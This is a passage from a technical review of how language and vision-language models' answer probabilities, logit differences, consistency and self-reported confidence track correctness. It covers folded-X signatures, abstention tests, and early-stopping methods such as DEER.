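The results were mostly the same for the Gemma models. The size of the logit difference predicted correctness at fixed evidence strength in every task that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, and the folded X appeared in all but one. The exception was Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where the logit difference on wrong answers stayed flat as the evidence got stronger, instead of falling as predicted. Kumaran and colleagues treat this result as neutral. They left out Gemma 4's size task because the model was right only 50.9% of the time.

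In the shape task, evidence strength predicted Gemma 4's errors better (AUROC 0.908) than the logit difference did (0.815). Combining the two raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.922. A signal can therefore show all four signatures and still predict errors less well than image difficulty does.

### How a fixed bias can imitate the pattern

A consistent preference for one answer could produce the last two signatures without anything like noise. In the size task, Qwen was biased against answering "below", and the lower circle had to be about 6% larger before Qwen chose it half the time, a shift of 0.08 on the task's logarithmic scale.

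A noiseless model with this shifted boundary, and a logit difference proportional to the distance from it, would be wrong only when the lower circle is larger by less than 0.08. Its confidence in its wrong answers would fall as the size difference approaches 0.08, which is the falling half of the folded X. At a strength of 0.05, it would be right when the upper circle is larger (distance 0.13) and wrong when the lower one is (distance 0.03). The size of its logit difference would therefore also predict correctness at a fixed strength.

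How much this matters depends on the size of the bias relative to the range over which the model is unsure. In the table, that range runs from the point where the model chooses an answer 25% of the time to the point where it does so 75% of the time. The last two columns give the change in the size of the logit difference per unit of strength, and only their signs can be compared between rows. The last row is for the reasoning model described below, whose range is calculated from the fitted slope.

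| Model and task | Bias | Unsure range | Slope when right | Slope when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, contrast | 0.019 | 0.088 | +8.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, size | 0.080 | 0.090 | +7.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3, contrast | 0.010 | 0.099 | +48.7 | flat |
| Gemma 3, shape | 0.003 | 0.039 | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Gemma 4, contrast | 0.043 | 0.038 | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemma 4, shape | 0.002 | 0.015 | +150.9 | −34.6 |
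| Gemini Flash 3, contrast | 0.014 | 0.018 | +13.8 | −19.1 |

Bias can't explain everything, because the folded X is clear in the shape task, where the boundary was centred on each model's own preference. But it could account for part of the pattern in Qwen's size task and in the contrast results for Gemma 4 and Gemini. In the contrast task, Gemma 3 has the smallest bias and is also the model with the flat error slope. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the fixed-strength test for Gemma 3's size task relative to the model's own boundary, and the logit difference still predicted correctness. Repeating both this test and the folded X analysis relative to each model's own boundary in every task would show how much of the result depends on bias.

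### Comparing cities from memory

Kumaran and colleagues also asked which city in each of 50,000 pairs has more inhabitants. The strength of the evidence is measured by the ratio of the two populations, which is only a rough guide to what a model can recall about the cities.

Qwen was right 61.8% of the time. It strongly preferred option A, and city B had to be about 1.7 times as large as city A before Qwen chose it half the time. Even so, the average logit difference followed the population ratio, and its size predicted correctness when the ratio was held fixed. That size rose with the ratio on right answers and fell on wrong ones, a pattern called a folded X. Gemma 3 showed a sharper folded X at about the same accuracy (60.5%).

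Yet the AUROC of the logit difference was only 0.59 in both models. The signatures describe how confidence varies with evidence and error, and confidence can follow the expected pattern even when the signal is mostly noise. Using these probabilities for selective answering on the city task would help very little.

### Whether models act on the signal

In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen its own answer to a contrast question and asked whether to give it to the user or abstain. They told it to abstain if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Accuracy was 92.2% over all answers and 99.95% over those it released.

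The size of the logit difference predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the strength of the evidence. Qwen's decisions agreed on 91.6% of trials with a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences. Two rules that each withhold 87.7% of answers at random would agree on 78% of trials. If the logit-difference rule released as many answers as Qwen did, it released about two-thirds of the answers that Qwen released.

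Qwen was therefore selective, but it didn't follow the instruction, because the answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% it was told to require. Kumaran and colleagues chose the wording because more permissive prompts made the model release nearly everything and stricter ones made it withhold nearly everything. The result suggests that the logit difference, or something closely related to it, influences whether the model abstains, but not that the model can apply a stated probability threshold.

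*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, examined this influence more directly. The researchers gave several models text-only factual questions with four options. They first recorded GPT-4o's answer probabilities, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The first-round probabilities, rescaled with a temperature of 4.1, predicted abstention in the second round much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

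But GPT-4o used only part of the information in its probabilities, which were usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones (AUROC 0.90). If the scores for right and wrong answers were each normally distributed, answering only the most confident 43% of questions would have given an accuracy of roughly 94%. GPT-4o answered 43% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The prompt may partly explain this, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

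For causal evidence, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted the model's average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% when they pushed confidence down as far as they could to 7.0% when they pushed it up. In a statistical analysis, shifts in the option probabilities accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned those probabilities into a decision accounted for 26.2%.

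The vector may represent more than confidence. The researchers selected the questions by how far the best answer's probability exceeded the abstain option's, so a vector that encoded only a preference for answering over abstaining would have had much the same effect. The intervention shows that something closely tied to the option probabilities controls abstention, but it doesn't isolate a representation of being correct.

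Decoding the activations just before the answer also showed that the output probabilities lose some of the model's internal information about confidence. Verbalised confidence predicted abstention separately, so it isn't just a restatement of the answer probability. GPT-4o and Gemma could write at most three tokens in these experiments, so they had no room for a reasoning trace.

### Reading a reasoning model at 90% of its trace

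The only reasoning model in the perceptual experiments is Gemini Flash 3 preview, which appeared in Licht's emotion-rating study as Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a reasoning model has no well-defined answer logit until it commits to an answer, and that the signal saturates once it has stated one. They therefore chose a readout point shortly before the end:

1. Gemini reasoned step by step and finished with a one-letter answer.
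2. They cut the trace at 90% of its length.
3. They gave Gemini the shortened trace, asked the original question again, and recorded the logit difference between the two answers.

Datta and colleagues cut traces in a similar way, but they record which answer the model gives, whereas Kumaran and colleagues record how strongly it prefers that answer.

On the contrast task, Gemini showed the same signatures as the other models. Its choices depended steeply on the evidence, and the size of the logit difference predicted correctness at a fixed evidence strength. The folded X was clear across 14,571 right answers and 1,811 wrong ones. But Gemini's bias was nearly as large as its unsure range, so bias may partly explain the folded X.

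Accuracy at the 90% cut didn't differ significantly from accuracy after the full trace, so the readout reflects much the same choices as the finished answers. The similar accuracy also suggests that Gemini's answer was usually fixed by then. Even so, the logit difference was still graded.

Kumaran and colleagues report the signatures only at this cut, so their results don't show when the signal would have stopped being useful. A cut at a fixed percentage also falls at different points in the argument. It removes the last 10 tokens of a 100-token trace but the last 200 of a 2,000-token one. Some traces may also state their conclusion before the cut.

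*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each trace. It counts the model as having made a guess when the answer's probability passes the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value after the full trace. If the probability starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.9, the threshold is 0.6. Measuring the logit difference just before that point would avoid a stated conclusion better than cutting every trace at 90%.

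### Counting and finding objects in blurred scenes

Kumaran and colleagues then tried a task closer to ordinary visual reasoning, using CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects that differ in shape, colour, material and size. Qwen and Gemini answered questions about whether two groups contained the same number of objects, or whether a certain object was present, as the images became more blurred. Gemini's answers again came from the 90% cut.

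In the table, AUROC measures how well the amount of blur separates right answers from wrong ones, first alone and then combined with the size of the logit difference. The slopes show how the size of the logit difference changes as the image gets sharper.

| Model and question | Accuracy | AUROC, blur | AUROC, blur and logit difference | Slope when right | Slope when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
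| Qwen2.5-VL, counting | 73.8% | 0.666 | 0.726 | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, existence | 76.1% | 0.774 | 0.825 | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Gemini Flash 3, counting | 73.4% | 0.632 | 0.703 | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 3, existence | 72.1% | 0.673 | 0.703 | +0.62 | +0.14 |

The logit difference added information in all four cases. It generally still did after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the number of objects, how crowded they were and other features of the scene, though they couldn't complete one of the analyses of Gemini's counting.

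Gemini's results are better evidence than Qwen's, even though the gains are no larger. Qwen tended to answer "yes" regardless of the image, so Kumaran and colleagues kept only the questions for which "yes" (or "equal") was correct. On those questions, large logit differences can predict correct answers even if the model's output doesn't depend on the image. For example, if the logit difference in favour of "yes" varies randomly around +1, large differences will nearly always favour "yes" and therefore be correct. Gemini had no comparable tendency, so its data include questions with either answer.

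Neither model showed the folded-X pattern. The slope was clearly positive for right answers and close to flat or slightly positive for wrong ones.

### Why the folded X might be missing

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the missing folded X doesn't count against the theory. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so there is no scale running from strong evidence for "no" to strong evidence for "yes". Nobody knows how blur affects the model's decision variable. The prediction in the contrast task depended on having such a scale and knowing how contrast affects the decision variable.

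*The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) offers a more specific explanation by showing that the pattern appears only when the observer can't tell how difficult each case is. Someone looking at a traffic light through heavy rain can see the rain as well as the light, and should take both into account. The same applies to blur, which is just as visible.

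In the earlier example, the typical size of $d$ on an error was 0.64 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.37 at a strength of 2. An observer who doesn't know the strength should give these wrong answers probabilities of 0.74 and 0.65 of being correct. An observer who knows the strength should give them 0.65 and 0.81, so confidence rises with strength even on wrong answers. With partial information about difficulty, the slope can take any value between these two cases, including zero.

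This makes the CLEVR result easier to reconcile with well-founded confidence. But it also means an ideal observer could produce a falling, flat or rising slope on errors. To use the slope as a test on complex images, researchers would first have to establish how much information the model has about each image's difficulty.

### A probability or only a strength of evidence

Even when the folded X appears, it doesn't show which computation produced it. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* compared seven ways of computing confidence from a neural network, including the softmax probability, entropy and the gap between the two highest scores. All seven gave lower confidence to errors on the easy task than to errors on the hard one, though the difference was tiny for the softmax probability. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*,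 likewise found that the pattern appears whether or not confidence comes from the same internal variable as the choice.

Kumaran and colleagues are therefore justified in describing the logit difference as a readout of the evidence, but not in contrasting it with "heuristic" scores in general, because several simple heuristics would pass the same test. They acknowledge that their signatures can't distinguish a true probability of being correct from any other quantity that rises and falls with it.

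*Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) gives an example in which the same raw evidence implies different probabilities that an answer is right. The raw evidence is 1 in three conditions, from hard to easy, but the odds that the answer is right are 1.6, 2.7 and 7.4 to 1, or probabilities of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88. If a model's logit difference followed the raw evidence, it would be the same in all three conditions.

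A threshold chosen on clear photographs would then accept too many wrong answers on poor ones, and a single temperature couldn't correct the confidence on both. Ranking would also be less accurate. Evidence of 1.2 in the hard condition means a probability of only 0.65, but it would rank above evidence of 1 in the easy condition, which means 0.88.

To test whether a model's logits follow raw evidence or probability, researchers would have to vary the image's reliability separately from the evidence in it, for instance by adding the same visual noise to pairs of patches with different contrasts. Xue and colleagues ran this kind of test on people and found that confidence followed raw evidence much more closely than probability. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (Adler and Ma, 2018) found that people do take the reliability of what they see into account,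 but not in the way that probability theory requires. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test on the logits of a vision-language model.

### How this fits with poor ranking after a full trace

These results seem to conflict with those of Welch and colleagues, who found that answer probabilities ranked answers poorly after a completed trace, sometimes no better than chance. The most obvious difference is when the signal was read. At 90% of the trace, the logit difference may still reflect how strongly the image and the reasoning favour each answer. Once the trace has stated its conclusion, it also reflects how firmly the wording commits to that conclusion. This lowers ranking quality if the commitment varies for reasons unrelated to the evidence, as the masking results on OK-VQA suggest.

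But a cut at 90% probably won't avoid the problem entirely. Welch and colleagues argue that the model commits to an answer gradually during the trace, before stating it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) supports this in other reasoning models. The researchers stopped traces at several points, sampled eight answers at each point and measured how much they varied. The variation fell along the trace and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. However, eight samples give only a coarse measure. A model with a probability of 0.95 on its answer will give that answer all eight times in about two-thirds of cases, so the sampling could easily have missed differences that are visible in the logits.

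The tasks also differ. The contrast images range from nearly impossible to trivial, so any score that reflects difficulty will separate many right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen, for example, strength alone reached an AUROC of 0.864. On CLEVR, which is closer to a standard benchmark, Gemini's logit difference and the amount of blur together reached only 0.703. That is about the same as the 0.68 implied for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MMMU-Pro-Vision after a full trace, although that model's result on MathVista was much worse.

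The evidence from reasoning models is also limited. Kumaran and colleagues tested only one, on one of the three perceptual tasks and on CLEVR, and didn't give it the city comparisons. Gemini may also differ from the Qwen models in how its traces affect its answers. A direct test would measure the logit difference in the same model on the same images with no trace, with the trace cut off at several points, and after the trace's final sentence, then compare the AUROCs.

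## What happens to confidence as models think longer

Some researchers have measured a model's answer probability after many different amounts of thinking, instead of only comparing a direct answer with a reasoned one. In an early study, *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested two text-only reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. Both models became more confident in their right answers as they thought for longer, which seems to favour longer thinking.

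### Forcing a model to think for a set length

A reasoning model normally ends its own trace by writing an end-of-thinking marker. Jurayj and colleagues instead controlled the trace's length with token budgets from 500 to 8,000, in steps of 100. If the model wrote the marker before using up its budget, they replaced it with the word "Wait" so that the model kept reasoning. When the budget ran out, they inserted the marker themselves, and the model had to answer from what it had written so far.

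Confidence was measured as the sum of the answer tokens' log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of the sequence probability. Every AIME answer is a three-digit number, so differences in length couldn't distort the scores. The model answered only if its confidence passed a probability threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

At a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered every question, and accuracy rose with the thinking budget. The average probability of R1's correct answers also rose, even though that group grew to include more problems. At a threshold of 0.95, the models gave few answers on small budgets, but those answers were very accurate. They gave more answers on larger budgets, and the accuracy of the answers given could fall.

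This can happen while the model improves. Suppose 5 of the 30 answers pass the threshold at a small budget and all 5 are right, while 20 pass at a large budget and 16 are right. Accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, but the model has solved 11 more problems. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, the total rises from 5 to 12. Jurayj and colleagues call this scoring "Jeopardy odds", after the quiz show, and want researchers to report it alongside ordinary accuracy.

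They also consider a penalty of 20 points for a wrong answer. The large budget would then score 16 − 80 = −64, and the small budget would still score 5. In general, if a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering pays when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The break-even accuracy is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.952 for a penalty of 20. In the example, if the first 5 answers stay right, 11 of the 15 extra answers are right, or 73%. That is high enough for a penalty of 1 but far too low for a penalty of 20.

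Jurayj and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the larger number of answers. This explains how accuracy can fall without the model getting worse at maths, but not why its probabilities are too high. If the probabilities were calibrated, at least 95% of the answers above 0.95 would be right, however many there were. In the example, longer thinking makes the model better at maths but also overconfident.

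### Whether this contradicts the loss of ranking quality

Jurayj and colleagues conclude that more thinking can help models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, whereas Welch and colleagues found that reasoning made the two harder to separate. But confidence in right answers can rise without improving separation, and Jurayj and colleagues report neither AUROC nor PRR, which measure separation.

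Confidence in wrong answers seems to rise as well. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, interrupted text-only reasoning models at many points and measured the average token probability of the answers they gave. Confidence tended to increase even on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Right and wrong traces were harder to tell apart at later steps because their confidence scores overlapped more.

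Some of that overlap may be a selection effect. On AIME problems, correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect traces more than 25,000. Correct traces still running at a late step are therefore unusually long. They probably come from hard problems, which may lower their confidence.

The low token budgets also make the AIME test different from Welch and colleagues' test of vision-language models. Without a token limit, a 32-billion-parameter R1 model writes several thousand words on an AIME problem, so after 500 tokens it has barely started and can only guess. Its answer probability should be low then, and much of the later rise reflects the model solving the problem. The vision-language models could already answer many of their questions directly, so they had less to gain from reasoning.

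Mathematics may help too, because a wrong step often leads to a contradiction that the model can detect. But subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because MathVista is also mathematical and the answer probabilities of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking ranked its answers there almost at random. A model that misreads a number in a figure may never reach a contradiction.

The sample is also very small. All 76 budgets use the same 30 problems, so the points on the curves are far from independent. In the invented example, the 95% interval for accuracy is 48% to 100% with 5 right out of 5, and 56% to 94% with 16 right out of 20, so a fall from 100% to 80% could be chance.

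R1-32B and s1-32B improved about equally when they had to answer every question, but R1-32B scored much better at larger budgets under Jeopardy odds with a threshold of 0.95. Its probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than s1-32B's did. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general loss of ranking quality, though the rise in accuracy does count against the lock-in model.

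### Stopping when a trial answer is probable

A model often reaches its final answer well before it stops reasoning. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B is asked how old Allen will be in ten years if Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. When prompted for an answer after 0, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens of reasoning, the model gave 99, 99, 112, 119 and 109. The last answer is correct and did not change at the two later checks, but the model kept reasoning until it had written 1,060 tokens.

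Several methods try to save those later tokens by stopping once the answer probability is high. The best known is DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced for text-only models. It works as follows:

1. Let the model reason until it writes "Wait", which often marks a change of approach.
2. Replace that word with a prompt for the final answer, and let the model write a trial answer.
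3. Average the probability of the most likely token over the $n$ tokens of the trial answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v \in V} p(v \mid \text{question, trace so far, prompt}, a_{<i})$$

4. If $C$ is above a threshold, end the trace and let the model write its conclusion. Otherwise discard the trial answer and carry on reasoning.

The threshold in the released code is 0.95. Across four R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, DEER shortened the output by 30% to 43% on average and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The published version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers 11 models and ten benchmarks, where DEER shortened traces by 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

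The accuracy gains from stopping early may depend on the baseline. In the first version, Yang and colleagues always took the most likely next token, and in one of their examples the full reasoning keeps repeating its checks and never reaches an answer. Stopping early would make the model answer in such a case.

In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) sampled the tokens instead and tested DEER on newer Qwen3 models. With the 8B model, DEER used 30% fewer tokens than full reasoning, but average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.3%. With the 14B model, it used 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.0%. With the 32B model, it used 23% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.1%.

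These models are known to be overconfident. *DEER* (2025) describes Qwen3 as "over-confident" in its code notes and makes two changes for that model. The first replaces the ordinary average of the token probabilities with a geometric mean. For a four-token answer with probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.81, this lowers the score from 0.953 to 0.949, just below the threshold. The second requires the model to write its own end-of-thinking marker after the trial answer.

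The second change probably matters more. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Xiang and colleagues found that stopping on confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy of three versions of DEER. Stopping only when the model wrote the marker did better. So some of DEER's success with Qwen3 doesn't come from the answer probability.

### How often the model stops on a wrong answer

Yang and colleagues don't report how many early stops ended in a wrong answer, but their other figures imply a minimum. On AIME 2024, the 14-billion-parameter model stopped early on 27 of the 30 problems and got 18 of the 30 right. At most 3 of the 12 wrong answers came from problems where it didn't stop early, so at least 9 of the 27 early stops ended in a wrong answer. The same calculation works for their other benchmarks.

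| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Stopped early | Stops on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.0% | 87.0% | 487 of 500 | at least 52 (11%) |
| AMC 2023 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 38 of 40 | at least 7 (18%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.0% | 52.5% | 145 of 198 | at least 41 (28%) |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27 of 30 | at least 9 (33%) |

If the probabilities were calibrated, stopping at a threshold around 0.95 would give an error rate of about 5% or less. Averaging over tokens can hide some doubt in longer answers, but the answers in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are single letters. At least 28% of the stops there were wrong, so the probabilities for these trial answers were clearly too high.

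DEER can still work because it only has to detect whether more reasoning would improve the answer, not whether the answer is right. Stopping on a wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy if the full trace would also have been wrong, as it was on half of the AIME problems. Implicit answer conditioning may even help, since a probability that rises when the trace settles on an answer is a reasonable sign that it has settled. The success of early stopping is therefore poor evidence that answer probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones.

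Dong and colleagues call a question "lost" if the early answer is wrong but full reasoning would have answered it correctly. They trained two versions of a small classifier to decide when to stop reasoning. One predicted whether stopping would lose the question, and the other predicted whether the current answer was right. On free-form maths with two Qwen3 models, the first version's token savings were 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points higher than the second's at the same limit on lost questions.

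A rule that waits for high confidence has the opposite problem on traces that never become confident, because it lets them run on. Hosseini and colleagues add a second way to stop. At step $i$, with confidence $c_i$, their method records a sign of trouble if

$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts because it gives 0.4, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.7 and doesn't count. The method adds up these signs, giving earlier ones more weight, and stops when the total passes a limit. It used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning and balanced accuracy against token use better than DEER did.

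The model still has to answer when this second rule stops it, so many of those answers will be wrong. Abstaining would make more sense for selective answering. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) studies rules that can either return the current answer or hand the question to a fallback when the model seems unable to solve it within the budget.

### Comparisons with simpler stopping rules

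Another stopping rule ends the reasoning once several trial answers in a row agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, compared this rule with DEER on competition maths. They generated each trace once and applied every stopping rule to it. They had decided in advance how much accuracy a rule could lose and how many tokens it had to save.

None of the 3,520 agreement rules met even the loosest of Mo and colleagues' three standards. DEER met all three, and under the strictest it used 28.2% fewer tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy. It also met the standards on two models held back for a final check.

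Agreement between successive trial answers fails because a model must give some answer when interrupted, and it may repeat a placeholder. In the problem about ages, two trial answers in a row were 99, which is Allen's present age. Early answers also depended on the wording of the request. Two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time near the end. The answer probability has an advantage here because it can show that a repeated answer is only weakly preferred.

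Token savings also depended on when confidence was read. On the problems where Mo and colleagues could compare both methods, reading confidence at transitions such as "Wait" saved 28.3% of tokens while losing at most one point of accuracy. Reading it at regular intervals, as in their own test, saved 13.9%.

Dong and colleagues compared early-stopping rules with a tougher baseline, cutting every trace at the same length. They tested 15 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, and required a statistical guarantee that each rule would lose at most 5% of questions. Rules based on one signal, including the trial answer's probability, saved fewer tokens than the fixed length in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, the rule needs a very high threshold to meet such a limit, so it rarely stops early.

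This comparison may be somewhat unfair to DEER. Dong and colleagues read the signals at fixed lengths, which Mo and colleagues found much less effective than reading them at transitions. Dong and colleagues also tested four signals together, which made the guarantee harder for each one to meet.

Combining the signals in a classifier worked better, but only on some tasks. On free-form maths with the Qwen3 models, the classifier saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more than the fixed length, and removing the confidence measures reduced its savings by 9.7 points on average. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, removing them increased the savings for all four models. The probability of a trial answer seems more useful for free-form maths than for multiple-choice questions, which fits with the AIME result depending partly on the task.

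On multiple-choice questions, a model may still hold useful information about whether its answer is correct. *Reasoning Theater* used its probe to decide when to stop DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU. The probe's confidence closely tracked the accuracy of the answers the model gave when forced to stop, and this carried over to GPQA.

A threshold that is safe on one task may not be safe on another. When Dong and colleagues set a rule on one benchmark and used it on a second, it lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. Resetting the rule with questions from the second benchmark brought the losses under the limit.

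### Thinking longer about images

All these tests of thinking budgets and trial answers used only text, and Xiang and colleagues leave multimodal reasoning to future work. No study seems to have varied a vision-language model's thinking budget and measured how well its answer probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. The closest evidence comes from Welch and colleagues' truncated MathVista traces, where confidence rose about equally for right and wrong answers.

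Early stopping could help or harm on such questions. Tian and colleagues found that on some perception benchmarks, long traces led models away from initially correct readings, so stopping sooner might raise accuracy in those cases. But a model that misreads a chart at the start could give a confident wrong answer at the first "Wait", and DEER would accept it before the model could recheck the chart.

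## Other confidence signals tested on the same models

Agreement between successive trial answers within a single trace was a poor guide to when the model should stop. Agreement between answers from separate traces is a different signal because each new trace can follow a different line of reasoning, but it requires several runs per question. Signals from a follow-up question or from the trace the model has already written require less computation.

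### Consistency

Welch and colleagues measured consistency over ten samples per question and took the most common answer as the model's answer. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of this consistency score, with direct answers before the arrow and reasoned answers after it.

| Model | Pets | OK-VQA | MMMU-Pro-Vision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.475 → 0.283 | 0.239 → 0.376 | 0.016 → 0.088 | 0.237 → 0.441 |
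| InternVL3-9B | 0.448 → 0.343 | 0.460 → 0.545 | 0.316 → 0.338 | 0.532 → 0.699 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.525 → 0.264 | 0.436 → 0.478 | 0.107 → 0.434 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.382 → 0.328 | 0.225 → 0.346 | 0.059 → 0.295 | 0.287 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Instruct → Thinking | 0.525 → 0.223 | 0.436 → 0.502 | 0.107 → 0.455 | 0.345 → 0.767 |

Reasoning improved the ranking in every comparison except those on the pet photographs. The largest gain was on MathVista, where the PRR of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 0.345 for direct answers to 0.684 with prompted reasoning and 0.767 in the Thinking model. The Thinking model's answer probability had a PRR of 0.011 on the same benchmark.

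Consistency is a weak signal for direct answers because all ten samples come from one distribution, which the model has already computed. Agreement among them is a rough estimate of the answer probability. An answer with a probability of 0.95 will appear in all ten samples 60% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.99 will do so 90% of the time, so both will often score 1. Sampling becomes useful when each answer follows a new trace, since the answer probability from one run doesn't reflect the answers other traces would have produced.

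The results fit this explanation. For direct answers, consistency had a lower PRR than the sequence probability in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. After prompted reasoning, it had a higher PRR in 15 of the 16.

The sequence probability of direct answers had a higher PRR than the consistency of reasoned ones in 13 of the 16 combinations, although it takes only a single pass and a token or two of output. Consistency usually doesn't rank answers better than the model could before it reasoned, but it restores a usable signal for someone who wants the accuracy that reasoning brings. On MathVista, for example, Qwen3-VL-32B got 70.9% right with single direct answers and 82.9% with a majority vote over ten reasoned ones.

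On the pet photographs, reasoning lowered the PRR of consistency in every model. The calibration figures suggest that reasoned answers disagreed with each other more often than direct ones did, rather than agreeing on the same wrong breed. If consistency was too high throughout, its average equals accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), which for Qwen3-VL-8B gives about 0.94 for direct answers and 0.87 for reasoned ones. Disagreement among the reasoned answers also had less to do with whether the answer was right. The decline is less certain than the PRR figures suggest, because the rank correlation between consistency and correctness rose on the pets in two of the four prompted models. Scores with many ties can produce such conflicts between metrics.

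Prompted reasoning lowered the ECE of consistency in all 16 combinations. Consistency was still often too high, with an ECE of 0.304 for Qwen3-VL-32B on OK-VQA and 0.336 for the 8B model on MMMU-Pro-Vision.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Ten traces from the Thinking model on MathVista take about 14,000 tokens, compared with 1,400 for one. The runs are independent, so a system with spare capacity can generate them in parallel to keep the delay short. Welch and colleagues found that ranking got gradually worse with fewer samples, so users can give up some ranking quality to save tokens.

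The averaged log-probability described earlier can use the same ten samples, but it ignores disagreement between their answers. Its PRR was only 0.036 for the Thinking model on MathVista, so extra traces help little unless the score compares their answers.

### Self-reported confidence

To measure self-reported confidence, Welch and colleagues showed the model the image again with the question and the model's answer, then divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". With prompted reasoning, the model first explained step by step why it was or wasn't confident. The "yes" or "no" then also follows a trace, so in principle it could be affected by the same conditioning as the answer. The table again gives PRR.

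| Model | Pets | OK-VQA | MMMU-Pro-Vision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.511 → 0.504 | 0.328 → 0.304 | 0.077 → 0.122 | 0.022 → 0.083 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.612 → 0.513 | 0.385 → 0.354 | 0.222 → 0.212 | 0.487 → 0.450 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.473 → 0.557 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.770 → 0.319 | 0.358 → 0.391 | 0.459 → 0.305 | 0.491 → 0.711 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Instruct → Thinking | 0.709 → 0.538 | 0.465 → 0.190 | 0.380 → 0.112 | 0.473 → 0.291 |

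Prompted reasoning raised PRR in six of the 16 combinations and lowered it in ten, mostly by small amounts. The average change was −0.05, compared with −0.31 for the sequence probability and +0.08 for consistency. The two large drops were in the Qwen models on pets.

Self-reported confidence sometimes beat consistency with much less computation. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.711 with one follow-up question, against 0.501 with ten samples. For its answers after reasoning, self-reports averaged 0.43 across the four benchmarks and consistency averaged 0.37. Consistency did better in the Thinking model, averaging 0.49 against 0.28 for self-reports. These results don't show which signal will work better for a new model, so a user would have to test both on questions with known answers. The raw self-reported values also need correction, since their ECE after prompted reasoning ranged from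 0.13 to 0.56.

### Entropy and length of the trace

Trace entropy is the average uncertainty of the next-token distribution over the whole reasoning trace. It includes the tokens generated before the model settled on an answer, so it may reflect uncertainty that no longer shows in the final answer tokens. Singal compared it with answer entropy on the yes/no questions described earlier and on a small set of more varied questions from VQAv2. The values are AUROCs for separating false "yes" answers from true ones on POPE and HallusionBench, and wrong answers from right ones on VQAv2.

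| Model and questions | Errors | Answer entropy | Trace entropy | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, POPE | 34 | 0.492 | 0.647 | 0.710 |
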